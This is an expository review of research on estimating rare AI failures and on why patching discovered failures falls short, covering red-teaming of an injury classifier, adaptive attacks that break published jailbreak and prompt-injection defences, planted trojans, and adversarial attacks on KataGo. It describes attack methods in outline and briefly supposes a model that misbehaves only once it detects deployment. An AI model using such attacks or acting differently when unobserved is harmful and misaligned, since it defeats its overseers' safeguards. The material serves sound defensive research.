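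The researchers tested the baseline classifier on 100,033 randomly drawn story snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. It missed two, or about 0.003 percent of the snippets it accepted, so someone checking accepted snippets at random would have to read about 36,000 to find one failure. The researchers also paid contractors to write snippets that would fool the classifier. Some worked unaided, while others had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The researchers then trained new classifiers on these failures (adversarial training) and repeated the measurements.

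| | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure, unaided | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work, but the random test did not show the improvement and was unlikely to, because the counts were too small. One intermediate classifier missed three injuries instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

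Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had hoped for a classifier in which nobody could find failures, and later said its first announcement had been too positive. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, such as an injury the text only implied. After publication, a researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakably violent example that the classifier accepted. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would not make it safer against other attacks.

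The researchers first compared the tool with random sampling. They estimated that finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and $10,000 by labelling random snippets. Critics objected that people without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling. The researchers agreed and ran the unaided tests, which showed that the tool cut the time needed to find a failure in the baseline classifier by about a third. The critics were right about how to measure the tool's value, but anyone deciding how far to trust a random test still needs the comparison with random sampling. The unaided result makes that comparison more worrying, because attackers did not need the tool.

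Ziegler gave Filan a reason to measure both quantities. Suppose a model behaves well in training but would misbehave once deployed. It might misbehave only when it sees a clear sign that training is over. Random tests would probably not include such a sign, but a deliberate search might find one. Or the model might misbehave at random, but so rarely that a failure would probably not appear in testing and probably would in a much longer deployment. A more precise estimate of the failure rate would help with the second case.

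### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test set to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals in ten tries may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

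They convert each probability *p* into a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries scoring above *ψ*, then

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From a test of 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the elicitation probability of the worst query in 100,000. They can also estimate the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>). That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. For 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 63 percent.

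In one set of tests, researchers used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 queries was to make Claude models produce a specific harmful statement about a dangerous substance. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in these tests because one language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and revises each query, or who uses a kind of attack absent from the test set, draws from a different distribution. The fitted line gives no information about how dangerous those queries are. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt in this way and leave the effect on their forecasts to later work.

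Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and two papers reduce the amount needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a copy of the model that has been steered towards harmful replies, then corrects for the steering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but take more of their samples from partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods address randomness in the model's replies, but neither limits which prompt an attacker can choose.

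### Estimating probabilities without waiting for a failure

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies random inputs instead of random replies. It estimates the probability that an input drawn from an exactly specified distribution will produce a given output. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words, and the output was one particular next token. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, which lay between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing.

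One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a substitute distribution where the rare output is more common. If the substitute makes a failing input 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average, but the method still has to find failing inputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to a model's replies, warns that estimates can collapse when the substitute distribution rarely produces some of the failures that matter.

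The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding a failing input. The best version splits the model's internal activation on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

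Importance sampling gave better results in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. The importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest outputs, while the older activation method tended to overestimate them. A new activation method had less bias overall but did worse when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. For safety, an estimate of zero that only means the search failed is more dangerous than an overestimate.

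All these probabilities depend on the chosen input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated, sometimes using only 200 queries, how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. They generated the prompts from random numbers, using a second language model's token representations. Changing the second model changed the prompt distribution and therefore the estimated risk, so they present their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

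Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. No input would then be outside the distribution, but some failures would be extraordinarily unlikely. Under a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts, the single failing prompt described earlier would have a probability of 10<sup>−94</sup>, while the smallest probabilities in their experiments were around 10<sup>−9</sup>.

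Estimation could still reveal some failures that no search can feasibly find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the hashes behave like random numbers. Their activation methods are an early attempt at similar estimates for trained networks, whose internal structure is much harder to describe.

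## Why training on discovered failures does not close the gap

When developers find inputs that cause failures, they usually patch the model or its filter. They pair each input with a correct response, add the pairs to the training data, and retrain.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor patches its guard model, a separate classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. Each round begins when staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the guard model and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 similar prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every prompt that the current guard model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then retrains the guard model on these prompts and on data kept from earlier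 rounds. Sangfor deploys the new version if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Patching uses failures that someone found before training began. Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop, so the attacks change as the model changes. Its objective is

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*)</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*′), *y*) ]

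Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, E is the average over training pairs, and *S*(*x*) is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for *x*. For small-perturbation robustness, *S*(*x*) is the norm ball around *x*. Training alternates between an inner search, which takes a few steps (often seven to ten for images) to raise the loss, and an outer step, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the inputs the search found. Patching replaces *S*(*x*) with a fixed list of known failures, so training no longer searches for new ones.

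The inner search seldom finds the true worst input. If it returns *x̂*, all we know is that

*L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x̂*), *y*) ≤ max<sub>*x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*)</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*′), *y*).

Training therefore lowers the highest loss the search finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst loss. The loss can reach zero on every input the search finds and still be high on an input it missed.

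If the attacker may submit any input at all, *S*(*x*) becomes the whole input space *X*, and the objective becomes

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*x*′ ∈ *X*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*′), *y*\*(*x*′)),

where *y*\*(*x*′) is an acceptable response to *x*′. The average over training data has gone, because the worst input no longer depends on where the search starts. The label inherited from *x* has gone too, so someone has to judge each input the search turns up. And the search cannot finish, since even a trillion tries would cover only about one in 10<sup>82</sup> of the possible 20-token prompts.

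Training on discovered failures directly constrains the model only on inputs the search covered. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises from those points, which the training objective does not control. Experiments can measure this generalisation by training against one attack and testing against another.

### Testing against attacks left out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image classifiers on 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most common kind of adversarial training lets the attacker change each pixel by up to a fixed amount (an *L*<sub>∞</sub> limit). The researchers tested the classifiers against six attacks that this training did not include. Four were new: simulated fog, simulated snow, textured noise and changes to an image's JPEG compression. The others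 warped the image or limited the total change across all pixels.

They scored a classifier's robustness to each attack by summing its accuracy at six attack strengths, dividing by the same sum for the best classifiers trained against that attack, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as those trained against the attack.

| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the training attack | Average score on six other attacks |
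|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a point, training against one attack helped against the others. Beyond that, the classifiers grew more robust to the training attack but less robust to the others, which a test using only the training attack would not have shown. Training with a limit on the overall size of the change, measured by the *L*<sub>2</sub> norm, did better, averaging 50.7, although accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.7 to 76.8 percent. Training against both attacks together took twice the computing power and raised the average only to 50.9. Classifiers trained directly against a given attack scored above 80 on it.

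Some of the protection transferred, since 50.7 is far above 14.0. But every attack in the test started from an ordinary photograph and preserved its content. Far OOD inputs differ from the training attacks much more than fog differs from pixel noise, so transfer to them is probably weaker, though this experiment did not test it.

Later work found less transfer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) briefly trained an existing ImageNet classifier against small perturbations and tested it on 18 attacks from an expanded version of the same collection. Most of the versions saved during training were less robust to these attacks than the original classifier, although some were more robust.

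Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to detect and reject images that had fooled a classifier. They trained it on one attack procedure with an *L*<sub>∞</sub> limit. On CIFAR-10, this attack still got past the detector 57 percent of the time, and two attacks that had the same limit but were not used in training succeeded equally often. An attack with an *L*<sub>2</sub> limit got past it 96 percent of the time. The pattern was the same on SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

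On STL-10, which has larger images, the *L*<sub>2</sub> attack succeeded less often than the training attack (38 percent against 51). The sizes of the permitted changes may explain this. The training attack could change a CIFAR-10 image by an *L*<sub>2</sub> distance of at most about 1.7, so an *L*<sub>2</sub> limit of 3 reaches well outside the region that training searched. For an STL-10 image at its original size, the training attack's maximum is about 5.2. Changing the search procedure had little effect on the detector, but going outside the region searched in training apparently had a large effect.

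Deployed products are still vulnerable even to small perturbations. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using a decade-old technique and publicly available models. The images also fooled commercial systems whose weights the researchers could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models, attacks meant to make a model misidentify people or to evade content filters succeeded 22 to 100 percent of the time.

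### Fixes that attach to surface features

A network can fit a set of patched examples by learning what they look like instead of what makes them harmful. The injury classifier's developers suspected that it had partly learned their contractors' writing style. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, a 2026 paper, offers more direct evidence by comparing language models' answers to the same harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning against prompt attacks. The fine-tuned models relied on particular words and on where text appeared in the prompt, which affected their answers.

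Sangfor's original guard model had a similar fault. It blocked 67 percent of harmless prompts that used role-play, a format common in jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce output its developer has forbidden). The company's patch included harmless role-play as well as harmful examples, and false alarms fell to 1.7 percent. Surface learning is therefore partly a fault in the training data, which developers can correct if they know which feature the model relies on.

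Surface learning also lets attackers succeed with simple rewrites. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained language models remain vulnerable to requests put into the past tense or translated into another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the range of ordinary prompts. They therefore use another language model to generate a wide variety of likely prompts and responses, then run adversarial training on those. This method produced substantially more robust models than earlier methods, but it targets gaps within the ordinary range of text, not far OOD prompts.

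### Attackers who move after the defender

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a file. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

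Each attack repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best and revised them. The researchers did this in four ways. The first used the target model's gradients, and the second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. They also checked successful attacks by hand because their automated attackers sometimes exploited the scoring.

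| Approach | Defence | Result of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | 95% or more |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
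| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not comparable across defences, because they used each defence's original benchmark and measure of success. The table still shows that none of the original near-zero results held up.

MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on examples of prompt injection, is the clearest test of patching. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, succeeded against it 2 percent of the time. The evolutionary search raised that to 96 percent, compared with 100 percent against the original Llama model. The training stopped few attacks but slowed the search, raising the median number of queries before a first success from 14 to 37.

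Combinations that used GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model held up better, with the search succeeding on 47 to 81 percent of tasks, depending on the defence. Much of this resistance came from the model itself, since the search succeeded on only 75 percent of tasks without any added defence. The researchers expect a larger search budget to break these combinations too, but they did not try one.

The researchers also compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. However, this compares the combined attempts of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against people,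 especially when many people try.

According to Nasr and colleagues, work on images supports the same conclusion. Training on attacks prepared in advance fails against new ones. Searching for new attacks during training gives meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack searched for. Their own experiments test a finished defence against an attacker, without giving its developers a chance to respond. Continual patching would give them that chance, as it did in the repeated contest over KataGo.

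### The cost of a new attack and the cost of a fix

If a new variant takes less effort to find than the last one took to fix, a developer who keeps patching will keep falling behind. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies measured both kinds of effort on the same system. In the AgentDojo tests, the search usually needed fewer than 100 queries to find its first success on a task. A round of Sangfor's patching takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, down from 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. These figures are not directly comparable, because a successful search works on one task, while a Sangfor patch covers a whole class of threats.

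Software security offers an analogy. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing vulnerable programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. In one of those wins, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacking agent read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. The analogy is also imperfect because a software repair changes specific lines of code, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour on many inputs at once, for better or worse.

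### Fixes that block legitimate inputs

A developer can try to block new variants in advance by making a fix broader, but broad fixes often block harmless inputs too. At the extreme, a system that refused every input would stop every attack but be useless.

In the AgentDojo tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of ordinary tasks with no added defence. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, it completed 39 percent. It also completed 39 percent with Protect AI's filter, which still let through 90 percent of adaptive attacks. With PromptGuard it completed 72 percent, but that filter did little to stop attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would still provide their modest protection if developers adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

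Other defences also make AI systems worse at harmless tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeHarbor, which looks up stored safety rules for each request. An AI agent handling customer records completed 87 percent of harmless tasks without SafeHarbor and 39 percent with it. The paper's own method, also a broad defence, caused a much smaller drop.

### What fast patching can achieve

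The best case for patching rests on responding quickly to each new attack rather than stopping every attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response* with six known jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on one successful example of each strategy, then fine-tuned a guard model on the variations and harmless prompts. Attack success fell more than 240-fold on new examples of the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies, such as those using a different encoding. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

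Much of the reduction in the success rate came from the generated variations. When the researchers trained only on the observed examples, the rate averaged about 12 percent across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3 percent when they used all the variations.

Every test attack belonged to one of the six strategies that the defence had already seen, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated guard model. The experiment therefore suggests that the defence generalises within a family of attacks, but doesn't show whether it generalises to a new family. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response depends on noticing attacks quickly and on each failure doing limited harm. If a single bad output could cause a catastrophe, a patch the next day would come too late.

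Le and colleagues tested continual patching against attackers that adapt. In their system, a judge model checks after each task whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a general rule about the failure. On later tasks, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions, without changing the model's weights. Two automated attackers, which revise their prompts after each failure, succeeded on 98 and 50 percent of harmful requests against an undefended model. The system cut these rates to 18 and 8 percent, compared with 80 and 35 percent for the best of four fixed defences. When one of the attackers did succeed, it typically needed about 11 attempts instead of 3.

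A further test, on a different model, separated the effect of the rules already learned from the effect of continued learning. The attacker's success rate was 23.4 percent with no defence, 13.4 percent when the system stopped learning after 100 requests, and 9.4 percent when it kept learning. On one set of harmless tasks, the rules raised the refusal rate from 0 to 5.1 percent.

These attackers were adaptive, but each kept using the same general method, and the system learned from that attacker's earlier successes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may work less well on attacks very different from past failures. The defence also learns only from failures that the judge detects.

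Sangfor's records are the closest thing to a test of whether old patches help with the next new threat. Between April and June 2026, its system fixed 14 of 15 threats that had appeared in live use or in reports from staff and researchers. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores for six of them in order. The F1 score falls when the guard model misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. The table leaves out the first threat because no patches came before it.

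| New threat | Original guard model | After patches for earlier threats | After its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Patches for earlier threats raised the score on the next one by 3 to 11 points. Most of the improvement came only after the developers trained on the new threat. The researchers also reproduced separate versions of the three jailbreak techniques from published attacks, and the patches worked against these too, with scores of 92 to 97. Nobody ran an adaptive search against the patched model, and the system handles only single exchanges. The only threat the system could not fix was an attack in a language with little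 training data, because the models that write the practice examples are weak in such languages.

Another approach is to continually train a guard model against an automated attacker that expands its set of strategies, as in *DARWIN* (2026). The guard model caught an average of 95 percent of unsafe material on nine safety benchmarks, more than any other guard model in the comparison. Benchmark averages measure how well a model detects known kinds of unsafe material, so they are weak evidence of how well this one would withstand an attacker who targets it specifically.

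### Training against failures nobody has found

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for failing inputs. It splits the network into an early part *f*, which turns an input into internal features, and a later part *g*, which turns the features into an output. The attacker then alters the features instead of the input:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>‖*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

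Many different inputs may cause a failure by producing similar internal features. If so, training against those features could protect against all of these inputs, including ones that no search has found. However, the attacker can also create features that no real input would produce, so some of the training may target failures that could never happen.

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on failures that the models had not been trained to resist. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a particular response, and then trained the models on data without the triggers. They also used the 18 unfamiliar image attacks. For images, a combined measure of accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures improved 68 percent more with latent adversarial training than with the usual adversarial training. For a text classifier trained on the injury data, the advantage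 was only about 1 percent.

In Llama 2 7B, a language model, latent training removed planted trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, both methods entrenched a trojan further. The results also depended heavily on which layer the attacker altered, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a later version that targets chosen behaviours. The attacker alters the features to steer the model towards a specified harmful response, and training teaches the model to give a harmless one anyway. The developer no longer needs to know which input would cause the failure, but needs examples of the harmful behaviour. The attacker's changes still have a size limit, so the training covers only features close to those that the training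 prompts produce. A far OOD prompt may produce features well outside that range.

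## Repeated patching in Go

Researchers have followed several rounds of patches and new attacks in the board game Go and measured the resources each side used. Tseng and colleagues explain why the game should favour the defender. The rules are exact, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. An attacker has at most 361 points to play on, and the best programs play far better than any human. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary strength, as it often does in image classifiers, because perfect play would provide both.

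An idealised form of KataGo's self-play training provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues still expected the real KataGo to have weaknesses, because Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions and perfect play is infeasible. They wanted to know how hard these weaknesses would be to find.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. A player who fills every empty point next to an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board.

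KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. Users can set how many positions it searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needs to search only 64 positions per move to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected program. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it exploited a much more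 serious weakness.

In this second attack, which researchers call the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as an amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

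Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai with the same attack.

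### Training on known rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08 percent of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against patched versions, it won 47 percent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

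Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversary and raised its win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo from 0 to 92 percent. The fine-tuning took 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. KataGo's search was apparently limited in those games, since the retrained adversary won 65 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The table shows the best cyclic adversary that the researchers trained against each version.

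| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 positions | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any patch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each adversary was trained differently, so the rising win rates after May 2023 do not show that the patches made KataGo weaker. The last adversary in the table won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions, more than the adversary trained to beat that version.

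The result in the final row came after another patch, in February 2024, when Wu added positions from the researchers' two newest attacks to KataGo's training. One adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and the other's fell from 91 to 0 percent at 512. The researchers then took an adversary from 2023 and trained it against the newly patched program for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one V100 graphics processor). Training KataGo itself had taken about 41,500. The new adversary built a larger, more elongated ring. Pelrine imitated it and beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 positions on the third attempt.

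The other attack that Wu patched in February, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, does not use rings. They found it by starting the search from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to find something new. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one in return, but Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

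The gift adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 positions. Its training used 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The blunder is strange because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The sacrifice would not help KataGo even without the rule.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patches relied on positions people had collected. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they had KataGo play 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

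KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary and kept its defences against earlier ones. It rarely reached 100 percent, even though the adversaries played bad Go. After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more. The adversary then won 59 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 42 percent when it searched 65,536.

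They also trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary, but it too learned a cyclic attack. It won 81 percent of games at 512 positions, using less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. Most of the defended program's computing power went into KataGo's original training, though. The nine rounds of defence alone used about 4,400 GPU-days, and the attack used 1,401, about a third as many.

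When KataGo searched 4,096 positions, this adversary won only 4 percent of games. Another new adversary won 91 percent when KataGo searched 512 positions and 5 percent when it searched 4,096. The defence therefore made successful attacks harder to find, at least against a program that searches deeply. It also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, although still superhuman. The original program won 66 percent of games against the defended one when both searched the same number of positions.

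Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender has to do both, because this kind of defence cannot begin until someone has found an attack. Tseng and colleagues identify the compute needed to find attacks as the bottleneck. They suggest that more varied attack methods that use less compute might eventually let a developer train against enough examples to remove the vulnerability.

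### What more search can fix

Searching more positions weakens the attacks but does not reliably stop them. Against the unpatched KataGo, the original adversary's win rate fell from 97 percent at 4,096 positions to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at 10 million. Searching 10 million positions takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Pelrine's games suggest why search helps more against the gift attack than the cyclic attack. In a gift attack, the damage follows the mistake within a small, fixed number of moves, so a somewhat deeper search will reveal it. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 positions. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. KataGo's network also guides the search, and if it wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, it may direct little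 of the search there.

To compare this with ordinary play, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search is fixed. The program needed more extra search than that to overcome the strongest adversaries, so longer searches corrected these blunders less efficiently than they improved ordinary play.

An adversary's poor result against a program using deep search does not prove that the program is safe at that depth. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The adversary that won 42 percent of games against a program that searched 65,536 positions had trained only against opponents that searched up to 512.

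### Changing the network

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local test of a group's safety that fails when the group is large. To check this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman when it searches 65,536 positions.

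At that setting, a fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 positions. The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent. A failure on such a small board makes it less likely that the cause was a network too shallow to process the whole board.

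A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers did better in a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, it had what the paper calls an attack probability of 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional network. These were existing games, so the test does not show how the mixed network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

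According to KataGo's update log, its main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, after tests found them stronger and more efficient than earlier networks. The log lists no new defence against cyclic attacks, but this is only weak evidence that none was added, because the log never listed the 2022 patch either. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the new networks. The older transformer's failure gives reason to expect that the new networks have some version of the weakness, though they are stronger and had far more training data.

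### Why the fixes did not generalise

The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person who knows how to beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but the patched programs kept failing on new ones. The programs had learned to handle the rings in their training without learning a general rule.

Measurements inside KataGo's network fit this account. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The network's features were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on known attacks changed the features in the same places. The patch therefore seems to have changed the relevant part of the network, but a retrained adversary could still get around it.

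Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the original weakness. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots, so it won't learn to defend a ring if neither side tries to exploit one. They infer this mostly by elimination, since the same weakness appears in many programs that learned through self-play, and changing the architecture did not remove it.

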